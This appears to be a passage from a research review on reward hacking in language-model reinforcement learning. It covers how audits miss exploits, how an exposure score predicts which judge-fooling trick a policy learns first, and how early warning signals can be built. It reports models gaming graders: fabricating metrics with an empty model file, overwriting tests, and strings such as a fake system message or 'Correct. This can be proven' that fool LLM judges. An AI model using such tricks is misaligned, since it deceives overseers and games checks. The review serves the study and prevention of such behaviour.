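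### Does training create new behavior?

How well sampling works as an audit depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or makes existing ones more likely, which is disputed. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

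If the same is true of exploits, a large enough sample from the starting policy will contain every exploit that training could reinforce. An auditor who missed one would then have either taken too few samples or failed to recognize it.

One reply is that the training runs in these comparisons were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The paper reports that the model learned to solve some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. A second reply, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), taught a model individual operations on strings of text and then rewarded it for combining two of them. The model learned to combine longer sequences of operations than it had practiced, which did not happen when only single operations were rewarded.

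On this view, an exploit could fail to appear in any sample of practical size even though the policy can already carry out each part of the exploit. The auditor would have to look for the parts and consider how they might combine, or sample again later in training.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a language model gives nearly every string some probability. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 1.2% per attempt. A long training run may produce millions of answers and can reinforce behavior too rare for such a test to detect. The puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fit both accounts, because policies failed to learn a very rare action, but the habit of switching tools spread to an obstacle where the policy had never tried it.

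None of these researchers measured exploits. Yue and colleagues' view seems roughly right for an exploit as short as a bracket or a reasoning opener, which the policy either writes or doesn't. It is less convincing for exploits that take several actions with software tools, because these are more like the combined operations that Yuan and colleagues studied.

### Why audits miss exploits

Some audits miss an exploit because they have too few samples. An auditor who read 500 answers would probably have missed the test-overwriting exploit, because it appears in only 0.09% of answers and there is a 64% chance that none of the 500 contains it. Such misses are easy to quantify and, for moderately rare exploits, can be prevented with fairly few extra samples. But if an exploit appears in one answer in a million, the auditor would need about three million samples to be confident of seeing it. The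 choice of prompts also matters, since a policy may use an exploit only on the hardest ones.

In other cases the auditor tests the wrong kind of input. Even millions of ordinary answers might never have shown that Qwen2.5-72B accepts "Thought process:" alone as an answer, if none of them was a string of that kind. An independent check can reveal an exploit even when the auditor doesn't know its category, as long as the exploit appears in the sample and the check does not share the scorer's mistake.

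Audits can also miss exploits that policies reach through stepping stones. In one of Thaman's tasks, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model. It read the program that checked submissions and found that it looked for three performance figures and a model file but never opened the file. R1-Zero then invented the figures and submitted an empty file. It was a finished model rather than one in training, but the example shows how an exploit can begin with a harmless step, in this case reading the checker. If training rewards that step, the complete exploit may become hundreds of times more common, as in the earlier calculation.

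Finally, the policy may change after the audit. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions gave several models a tendency that an earlier audit could not have found. Reinforcement learning changes policies further, including by replacing one exploit with another. In one long run by Golechha and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to exploit the tests, lost nearly all its reward, and then learned to exploit them again, more reliably than before. A single audit in the middle of that run might have found almost nothing. Developers can repeat the audit during training without generating extra answers, since 13 training steps of 256 answers each already provide a sample of about 3,300. The extra work is checking those answers by some means other than the scorer.

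## Predicting the first exploit from how often it is sampled and how often it is accepted

Counting how often a policy tries an exploit measures only part of the risk, because the judge may reject most attempts. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the count by the judge's acceptance rate and tested whether the product could predict, before training, which exploit a policy would learn first. This is the most direct test so far of whether search can predict what a policy will learn in training.

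### Exposure

Suppose a policy writes N answers per training step and has a propensity p for some trick, and the judge accepts that trick at a rate FPR. Then

exposure = N × p × FPR

is the expected number of rewarded uses of the trick per step when training begins. For example, a policy that writes 256 answers per step might use trick A in 3% of them and trick B in 1.2%. If the judge accepts A on 20% of problems and B on 90%, A has an exposure of 256 × 0.03 × 0.20, or about 1.5, and B has one of 256 × 0.012 × 0.90, or about 2.8. The policy should therefore exploit B first, although it initially uses A two and a half times as often. If the judge accepted A on 60% of problems, A's exposure would be 4.6 and the prediction would change to A, even though B would still have the higher false-positive rate.

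Lyu and colleagues measured FPR by submitting one fixed string for each kind of trick to the judge on 471 problems. They used exact strings because a single string's acceptance rate can differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. To measure propensity, they drew 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each set of problems, about 5% as many as in a training run.

### Planting the tricks

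The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on math problems with whole-number answers. Before training, it produced tricks too rarely to test the idea. Even if a judge accepted all 19 tricks among its 174,760 answers, their combined exposure would be 256 × 19/174,760, or about 0.03. In the main experiment, no trick took hold with an exposure below 1.92, about 70 times higher.

The group therefore taught the policy to use the tricks. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the 14 strings. Each string replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The group prepared three starting policies and rotated the percentages among the strings, so that each string appeared once at each percentage. Without this rotation, a judge might accept the same strings that the policy already produced most often, which would make the effects of propensity and acceptance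 impossible to separate.

Four of the judges ranged from easily fooled to almost never fooled. The group trained each of the three starting policies against each of these judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for a total of 24 runs. The untrained policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Nine more runs, all on hard problems, tested whether the results held for three new judges. Three control runs used a policy fine-tuned without any tricks, and that policy learned none. The judge was the only source of reward in all 36 runs.

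Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. The group counted the wrong answers that used a trick and that the judge accepted. They recorded an *exploitation event* when the share of such answers for one kind of trick was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests, and took the first of these tests as the onset. Deng and colleagues used a much higher threshold, half of all outputs. The first exploit in this experiment is therefore the first to become noticeably more common, and another may dominate later.

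### What happened in the main runs

Twelve of the 33 runs with planted tricks had an event. In all 12, the first exploit was the trick with the highest exposure, the product of propensity and FPR. It also had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, so only exposure predicted it.

The group also used the AUROC to measure how well each score separated the tricks that a policy exploited from those it did not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited trick has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. A score unrelated to exploitation would have an AUROC of 0.5.

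| Score | First exploits identified, out of 12 | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | Cannot rank the tricks within a run | 0.379 |

The last figure is below 0.5 because the policies tended to exploit judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers. In the basic model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), all wrong answers have the same false-positive rate, and training eliminates them whenever the judge accepts right answers more often. R1-Distill-Verifier easily meets this condition on ordinary answers, yet policies learned to exploit it. It accepts a few kinds of wrong answer most of the time, which an average over all wrong answers does not show.

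Higher exposure also meant an earlier onset. For the 12 first events, the group fitted

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. For trick B, with an exposure of 2.8, the formula gives an onset at about step 100, with a 90% range from about 53 to 185. Before each of the 14 events in the main runs, including two in which another exploit followed the first, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the trick. The reward count per step had usually risen above the initial exposure by then, because training was already making the trick more common.

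The three new judges gave similar results. Five of their runs had an event. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all five, and the trick with the highest FPR came first in three. The group also took the exposure threshold of 1.92 from the runs with the first four judges and used it to predict whether each of the nine new runs would have an event. It was right about eight. The exception was a run against general-verifier that had no event despite an exposure of 2.74.

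### Hard and easy problems

All 14 events occurred on hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of them, the policy learned an exploit on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even tricks with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare.

Exposure cannot explain this because it counts rewards without comparing them with the group average, which a trick has to beat under GRPO. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, which they call expected advantage:

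p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. With the vulnerable judges' early acceptance rates of about 21% on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, trick B scores 0.020 on hard problems and 0.0065 on easy ones, so its initial push is about a third as strong on the easy problems. Trick A, which the judge accepts only 20% of the time, has a slightly negative score on hard problems and a strongly negative one on easy problems. It should become rarer in both cases, even though it earns 1.5 rewards per step at the start.

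Expected advantage identified the same 12 first exploits as exposure. Its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.993, mainly because it gave low scores to tricks on easy problems that the policies did not learn. The group treated it as a secondary analysis, so it has been tested less formally than exposure.

The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections. The difference in acceptance remained when the group looked at one collection alone, but they did not repeat the training on a single collection.

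Easy problems may not protect a policy from learning exploits under other kinds of reward. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect reports training a 1-billion-parameter model to follow writing instructions, with a hidden bonus in the reward for using the word "silver". The model used the word in half of its answers by step 38 when the instructions were almost impossible to satisfy, and by steps 47 and 51 in two versions where it satisfied them from the beginning. It took 58 or 77 steps when it could gradually improve at following the instructions.

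The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. A policy that already follows every instruction can still earn more by adding "silver". When a judge only accepts or rejects, a correct answer already earns the maximum reward, so an exploit cannot earn more.

### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure scores before training but fitted the timing formula to the finished runs. They then did ten more runs, recording the expected first exploit and the expected onset in advance.

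In four of these, they repeated an earlier run with one trick blocked by a rule, as if a developer had patched the flaw. They chose cases in which exposure and FPR predicted different first exploits after the patch. In two runs they blocked the trick with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same trick as before. In another, they blocked the original first exploit, and the policy exploited the trick with the next-highest exposure. The highest remaining exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in these three runs, and the onset fell within the predicted range each time. The highest remaining FPR predicted the wrong trick in all four.

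Exposure did not predict which exploit the policy learned in the fourth run, where the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The fake system message telling the judge to accept the answer had the highest remaining exposure, but it stayed rare because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary output. The policy instead learned to claim that "my advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct.

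Expected advantage correctly gives the system message a low score, but it does not fully explain the result. The trick it ranks first is a third one, an empty explanation that begins "Correct. This can be proven" but contains no proof. The judge accepted this explanation on 90% of problems and the claim about algorithms on 61%. Their exposure scores were almost equal, at 2.15 and 2.04. The result may be due to chance or to something that neither score measures.

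The other six runs used new starting policies, each with only two planted tricks. The tricks made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. In each pair, one trick had the higher propensity and the other had the higher FPR. Where the two runs of a pair have different values, the table gives both.

| Judge | Trick with the higher exposure | Other trick | Exposures | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
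|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim about algorithms: propensity 2.1% and 2.2%, FPR 61% | Empty explanation: propensity 0.6% and 0.4%, FPR 90% | 3.3 against 1.4, and 3.4 against 0.9 | Steps 82 and 81 | Steps 60 and 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "{": propensity 2.5% and 2.6%, FPR 69% | "Thought process:": propensity 0.7% and 0.6%, FPR 86% | 4.3 against 1.5, and 4.6 against 1.2 | Steps 62 and 59 | Step 40 in both |
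| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Empty explanation: propensity 1.4% and 1.6%, FPR 90% | Fake system message: propensity 1.9% and 2.0%, FPR 30% | 3.2 against 1.4, and 3.7 against 1.6 | Steps 84 and 74 | Steps 60 and 50 |

The trick with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Ranking the tricks by FPR alone would have been wrong in four of the runs, and ranking them by propensity alone would have been wrong in two. All six onsets fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide, with the upper end about 3.5 times the lower. The onsets also all came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the timing formula did not transfer perfectly to policies with fewer planted tricks.

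The group chose these starting policies to give clear predictions. They required the leading trick's exposure to be at least 2.5, and also at least 1.3 times that of the next trick. They abandoned another pair because the difference between its tricks was too uncertain. In the six runs, the leading exposure was 2.3 to 3.8 times the other. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six, which is good evidence that it works when it clearly favors one trick. The trick with the lower exposure came first in the only recorded close contest, which was between the empty explanation and the claim about algorithms in the fourth run with a blocked trick.

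### Why the first exploit may not last

In three of the six runs with two planted tricks, the other trick had its own event 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first trick's, and it had replaced the first trick by step 300. Its initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. In all three runs, the judge accepted it more often than the first trick.

The change happened because the group's average reward rose. Against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the average acceptance rate climbed from about 20% toward the bracket's 69% as brackets filled the groups. Another bracket then scored barely above the average, while "Thought process:", at 86%, still beat it clearly. In the runs where the empty explanation came first, the fake system message could not replace it because the judge accepted the message far less often.

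A trick with a higher acceptance rate can take over only if the policy still produces it. In one run against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the empty explanation had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the claim about algorithms remained the dominant exploit to the end. To predict how a long run will end, an auditor should therefore check the acceptance rates of all the tricks the policy might keep using, not just the highest exposure.

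### The two judges that Huang and colleagues compared

Exposure also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier but not the original model from which they made that verifier. They had averaged their probe results over several single-symbol responses and found the two judges almost equally vulnerable. When Lyu and colleagues tested exact strings, R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

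A policy that writes "{" in 4% of its answers earns about 6.5 rewards per step from R1-Distill-Verifier, which is above the threshold of 1.92, and about 1.3 from the original model, which is below it. The group trained the same three starting policies against both judges on hard problems. All three exploited R1-Distill-Verifier, but only one exploited the original model. That policy was the only one with a trick whose exposure against the original model passed the threshold.

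This explains the difference between the judges better than the suggestion that the policy was too weak. But the judges again used different prompts, so their acceptance rates may depend on the prompts as well as the fine-tuning. Nobody measured how often Huang and colleagues' policy wrote each string before training, so we cannot use exposure to explain why the policy found the bracket or why it did so at around step 450.

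### How much follows from the update rule

Part of the result would hold for any policy-gradient method, because a trick that the policy never writes, or that the judge never accepts, receives no reward to reinforce it.

The ranking itself also follows from a simple model of GRPO. For two kinds of answer, Rad and colleagues derive a growth law in which the growth rate is proportional to p²(1 − p)² times the difference in acceptance rates, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one kind is a rare trick and the other is the policy's ordinary output, this becomes approximately

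(1/p) × dp/dt = c × p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where c depends on the learning rate. The right-hand side is c times the expected-advantage score, which is therefore the trick's predicted rate of proportional growth at the start. Within a run, q₀ is the same for every trick. Exposure omits q₀, so it usually gives the same ranking when the judge accepts the leading tricks much more often than ordinary answers.

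A case from Deng and colleagues shows when the omission could matter. In one of their programming environments, the policy could see some example tests and earned the full reward for passing them, even if its program failed the other tests. Among the programs that passed only the examples, genuine but faulty attempts were initially much more common than obvious hard-coding, but hard-coding came to dominate. Exposure counts rewarded uses, so it would have ranked the faulty attempts higher. Hard-coding probably overtook them because many faulty attempts fail even the examples, whereas a program that hard-codes the examples' answers nearly always passes.

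The experiments by Lyu and colleagues show that this simple account can hold in a real network, where 14 tricks share the same parameters and training on one might affect the others. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula. Exposure weights log propensity and log FPR equally, but in the 12 runs with an event, giving log propensity anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times the weight of log FPR would still have put the right trick first.

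The timing data also fit more than one growth law. Exposure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the onset step. A score based on log(1/p)/(FPR − q₀), which corresponds to the replicator equation, where rarity delays onset only logarithmically, had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation for exposure is slightly stronger, but 14 events are too few to show which form is right.

Exposure also did not predict the early growth of the tricks in general. Its correlation with the change in each trick's share of training answers before the first event was −0.04. Many planted tricks became rarer because the judge rejected them, and exposure does not distinguish slowly growing tricks from disappearing ones.

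### The gain over measuring acceptance alone

Exposure's AUROC was only 0.037 higher than that of FPR alone, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.055. On the three new judges the difference was 0.017, which could have been due to chance. FPR alone does well on AUROC because most comparisons are easy. They include tricks that a judge almost never accepts and all the runs against xVerify-0.5B-I, which accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems.

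The extra measurement adds little when a developer is deciding whether to use a judge at all. In the 21 runs on hard problems with planted tricks, the judge's highest FPR predicted whether a run would have any event with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.981 for the highest exposure. The measurement matters much more to a developer who can repair only one flaw, since the trick with the highest FPR came first in only half of the 12 runs.

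The size of this advantage depended partly on the design. The highest dose was only about 13 times the lowest, whereas natural propensities can differ by many orders of magnitude. When they do, propensity might matter far more than it did in these runs. But if every exploit is extremely rare, exposure will predict only that the policy learns none of them during a short run.

### What a test on natural exploits would need

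Lyu and colleagues' preprint covers one small policy, one training algorithm and runs of 300 steps. The 12 main runs with an event came from only three starting policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent results. The direct test of whether larger doses caused more events was inconclusive (p = 0.056). In the 24 runs with the first four judges, two events occurred at a dose of 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. All nine involved just four of the 14 kinds of trick, which limited how strong the evidence could be.

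Planting the tricks also made the audit unusually accurate, because the group taught the policy the same strings that they had submitted to the judge. A natural exploit might appear in many wordings with different acceptance rates. The policy may also learn to write wrong answers that are harder to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In the first ten steps of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judges accepted the tricks about as often as in the audit, but this is weak evidence about much longer training.

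A test on natural exploits would need an independent check of the answers, so that researchers could also count exploits missing from their list. It would also need better estimates of small propensities, since a trick absent from Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples could still appear in up to 0.075% of answers. For a fixed string, an auditor can calculate the probability directly from the model instead of sampling. Using these probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.976, practically the same as using sampled frequencies. Averaging the log-probability over a string's tokens gave only 0.543, because the average favors short repetitive strings and does not measure how often the policy writes a string.

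This calculation is much harder for an exploit that many different programs could carry out. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often GPT-OSS 20B would use exploits at various stages of fine-tuning on them. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to cheating, then corrected for how rarely the model would begin that way. At the first stage, the model exploited about 2.9 in 10,000 problems, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. The method missed many early exploits because they came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating. The trend in the estimates did distinguish exploits that became common from those that did not, but this was an easy test because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data.

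Another Prime Intellect experiment suggests a simpler test. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden reward encouraged one word. The model already used the candidate words at different rates, without any planting. "Forgotten" started in 7.81% of stories and reached half of them after 11 steps, while "midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100.

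The natural words support the claim that common exploits tend to grow first, but the timing differs from that in Lyu and colleagues' runs. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" yet took only 1.6 times as long. The rarest words are less informative because all reported starting rates are multiples of 1/640. If the company used 640 samples, it saw "Tuesday" only once.

The reward was certain whenever the word appeared, so this experiment varied propensity but not acceptance. Researchers could vary both by rewarding several words at once, each with a different fixed probability. They could then compare the recorded exposures with the word the model adopted first, without planting anything in the starting policy. Prime Intellect reports that one such run can cost as little as $0.64 and take 30 minutes, so a researcher could afford hundreds of repetitions, including many with exposures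 close enough to make the prediction difficult.

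## What sets how soon an exploit is learned and how far it spreads

Lyu and colleagues predicted onset from exposure, using exploits that replaced the answer with a fixed string. Many exploits are more closely related to the task. For example, a medical answer that ends with kind wishes may score well with a biased judge and also be a good answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether an exploit's connection to the task affects how soon a policy learns it.

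### A judge with one planted bias

The group trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two data sets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. In both, a judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A real judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which two judges share the work:

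reward = clean score + α × bonus

The first judge gives the clean score, from 0 to 1. The second gives a bonus of 1 if the answer shows one chosen pattern and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5. The clean score is a stand-in for real quality, but in a check of answers from 24 training steps, it differed from human ratings by 0.095 on average.

Each of the eight runs rewarded one of four patterns on one data set. The lexical pattern was a favored word or phrase, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The others were a polite or reassuring ending (tone), a claim that the answer was good (self-praise), and a rigid division into three parts (format). Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the pattern had become common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and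 used the most frequent result.

| Data set | Pattern | Onset step (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68 to 79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91 to 95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115 to 161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301 to 443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460 to 466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478 to 492) | 0.53 |
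| VerInstruct | Tone | Never exploited | – |
| HealthBench | Format | Never exploited | – |

The policy began exploiting the tone pattern earlier than any other on HealthBench but never exploited it on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suspect that polite endings are too rare in answers to VerInstruct's tasks and that a much longer run might have changed the result, but they did not test this.

They call the time to onset an exploit's *discoverability* and the speed of its growth after onset its *exploitability*. They explain the two differently.

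### Exploits that go with good answers

To explain discoverability, the group measured how often each pattern occurred in good answers and in bad ones during the first 60 steps. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and calculated

odds ratio = odds of the pattern in successful answers / odds of the pattern in other answers

where the odds are the share of answers with the pattern divided by the share without it. Suppose 10 of 100 successful answers praise themselves, as do 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones. The odds are 10/90, or 0.11, and 17/83, or 0.20, and the odds ratio is 0.54. Self-praise is then more typical of bad answers. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pattern is equally common in both.

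Within each data set, patterns with higher ratios had earlier onsets. If ratio and onset were unrelated, this order would appear in both data sets about one time in 36. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a pattern together with the good answers it appears in, while the lower scores of bad answers work against a pattern typical of them.

The effect is probably too small to explain the delays by itself. Suppose half of the answers without a pattern succeed, and a success earns one point more than a failure, the largest possible difference. At an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of self-praising answers would succeed. Self-praise would then lower the clean score by 0.15 points on average, reducing the net gain from the 0.5-point bonus to 0.35. The lexical pattern on VerInstruct, with an odds ratio of 1.09, would have a net gain of 0.52. Under the two-option growth law, self-praise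 should take about 1.5 times as long as the lexical pattern if both start out equally common. It took four times as long, but the starting frequencies may well have differed, and the comparison does not control for them.

The relationship is also less robust than Wang and colleagues claim. They repeated two of the runs, lexical on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct, with α at 0.3 and 1.0. They report that the lower ratio went with the later onset every time, but their figures contradict this. With α at 0.3, the format pattern had the higher ratio, 0.88 against 0.79, but its onset was at step 316, later than the lexical pattern's at step 133. The order was also reversed with α at 1.0. With α at 0.5, the order was as claimed for the first 60 steps but not for the first 30. Six runs can show an association at most, and this one may hold only within a data set.

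### How fast an exploit grows after onset

The lexical pattern on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of top-scoring answers in 18 steps, while the format pattern on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern. It succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical pattern, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that an exploit spreads slowly if the policy has trouble producing it.

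That is plausible, but the only evidence is one pattern that was learned slowly. The success rates are also a poor guide to when exploitation starts, since the policy could praise itself on request 95% of the time and still took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for self-praise. EleutherAI had found a similar gap between ability and propensity in its earlier training attempts.

A larger bonus sped up the spread of the lexical pattern but had almost no effect on the format pattern. When α rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, the lexical pattern reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80. The format pattern reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. If the bonus caused the format pattern to spread, more than tripling it should have made the pattern spread at least a little faster. Some of the increase may instead have come from ordinary training on the clean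 score. Counting three-part answers in a run without any bonus would settle this.

Self-praise was the last exploit to be learned on both data sets, but it did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model that learned it on VerInstruct scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 31.7 before training. The models that learned the lexical and format patterns each scored 27.3. On HealthBench, self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, from 47.4 without a bonus.

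### Rare words and words that fit the story

Prime Intellect's self-published keyword experiments are a cleaner test of starting frequency, because acceptance was the same for every word. In the stories about an ancient forest, "ocean" started at 0.47% and "copper" at 0.31%, and they reached half of the stories after 44 and 45 steps. Both took about four times as long as "forgotten", although "copper" started out 25 times rarer than that word. "Copper" would have needed more than 200 steps if the time were proportional to rarity, and about 26 if it grew only with the logarithm of rarity, as under the replicator equation.

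Halving a word's starting frequency also seems to delay learning more when the word is already rare. Each halving added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean". These figures are rough, since "copper" probably appeared only twice and "ocean" three times in the company's initial samples, and the company reports no repeated runs.

Prime Intellect's experiments don't establish its conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at about 1 in 640, so with 128 answers per step the policy would have written it about once every five steps from the start. An exploit with a propensity of 1 in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the 12,800 answers of such a run.

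The model may also have been slow to learn "Tuesday" because the word doesn't suit the subject. A story about a forest can easily include a copper key, and rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else in the stories. When the company rewarded "Tuesday", "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model was writing a different kind of story to fit the word in. Someone unaware of the hidden reward might still have noticed those changes.

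The wording of the prompt also affected how soon the exploit was learned. In the experiments with "silver", the 1-billion-parameter model began to exploit the reward at step 64 without any extra instruction and at step 41 when told not to write about metals. A 3-billion-parameter model did so at steps 66 and 53, respectively. The company guesses that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "do not". If so, an auditor who samples without the training run's system prompt could underestimate the model's propensity for the exploit. The company did not test the effect of varying the size of the hidden reward.

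### Forecasting the onset of a known exploit

Deng and colleagues tried to include the settings of the run in the forecast. For every training prompt, their program, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, exploits the loophole, or does neither. In each simulated step, it samples answers from these probabilities and then adjusts them, with results on one prompt also affecting the probabilities for others. The researchers fit the size of these adjustments to real training runs.

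SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used to predict onset, the point at which a 4-billion-parameter model would exploit the loophole in half of its outputs. On eight combinations of settings it had not been fitted to, with ten real runs of each, its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs at the settings being predicted were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs differ so much.

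SimHack is impressively accurate, but it answers a narrower question than an audit does. It needs reference runs in which a policy has already learned the exploit, on problems from the same collection. With those runs, it can help a developer choose safer settings. Deng and colleagues used it to search for a better order of problems and found one that nearly doubled the time before exploitation took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation come sooner.

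Problem difficulty can also affect how common an exploit eventually becomes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier programming problems learned to exploit a flaw more slowly and used it less by the end. The researchers extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the easier problems had only delayed the exploit, and the rate of exploitation barely changed. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' results on easy math problems and makes delay a less likely explanation for those results.

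### Estimating an exploit before it is common enough to count

EleutherAI's estimates for GPT-OSS 20B, which were far too low at first, come from *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026). The group wanted a signal that would rise before an exploit became common. It fine-tuned the model, called the subject, on examples of 14 types of exploit in programming problems and saved checkpoints during training. It fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, called the donor, on exploits of the test problems with no reasoning before them. When the donor did reason, it often reasoned toward cheating, in wording the subject might plausibly use too. The group gave the subject the first few words of that reasoning and let it continue.

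Starting the subject off in this way makes exploits much more frequent, so the group corrected for it by *importance sampling*:

estimated exploit rate = average of [E × p(y)/q(y)] over openings y written by the donor

Here E is 1 if the subject exploits the problem and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the subject's probability of writing the opening itself, and q(y) is the donor's probability of writing it. Suppose the donor uses a certain opening once in 10 attempts, the subject would use it once in a million, and the subject exploits the problem 40% of the time after it. Each of these exploits has a weight of p(y)/q(y), or 0.00001. The opening therefore adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.00001, or 4 in 10 million, to the estimate, which equals its contribution to the subject's real exploit rate.

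With enough samples, the estimate would be correct on average if the donor could produce every opening the subject might use. In practice, the sample can miss the most important openings. Suppose the subject also begins one answer in 10 with a plan for handling unusual inputs, and one in 1,000 of those answers ends in an exploit. This opening adds 1 in 10,000 to the real rate, 250 times as much as the first opening. If the donor almost never begins that way, a sample of ordinary size will leave it out.

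EleutherAI compared the estimates with exploit rates measured by letting the subject attempt each problem repeatedly without help. For the first three versions of the subject, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Between the second and third versions, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by 50%. The last three estimates were too high, all above 100%.

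The trend in the first few estimates was more useful. For each type of exploit, the group fitted a line to these estimates and used its slope to predict whether the subject would eventually use the exploit in more than 10% of answers. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.90, or 1.00 with one more version included. With openings from a donor in a different model family, the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.82. With openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request, they were 0.27 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

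The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only 16 cases, and in eight of the ten where the exploit did not emerge, the model had never trained on exploits, which made the prediction easy. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model was given finished exploits to imitate, so the experiment does not test whether the signal would rise while a policy was still finding an exploit itself. It was also hard to predict timing from the early estimates, which were only slightly lower for the four types of exploit that appeared late than for those that appeared early.

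### Accidental exploits come first

To find out why the estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the subject's unprompted exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in three of the four exploits from an early version, 35 of 56 from a later one, and 32 of 192 from a still later one. The first exploits mostly looked like accidents, and the model seemed to cheat deliberately only after it had learned to cheat often.

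A keyword search can miss a model that plans to cheat but describes the plan in different words, and four exploits is a small sample. Still, such accidents are plausible. One of the flawed verifiers skips all its tests if the program contains a certain phrase, and the problem description hints at this. A model might copy the phrase into a comment because it looks like a formatting rule.

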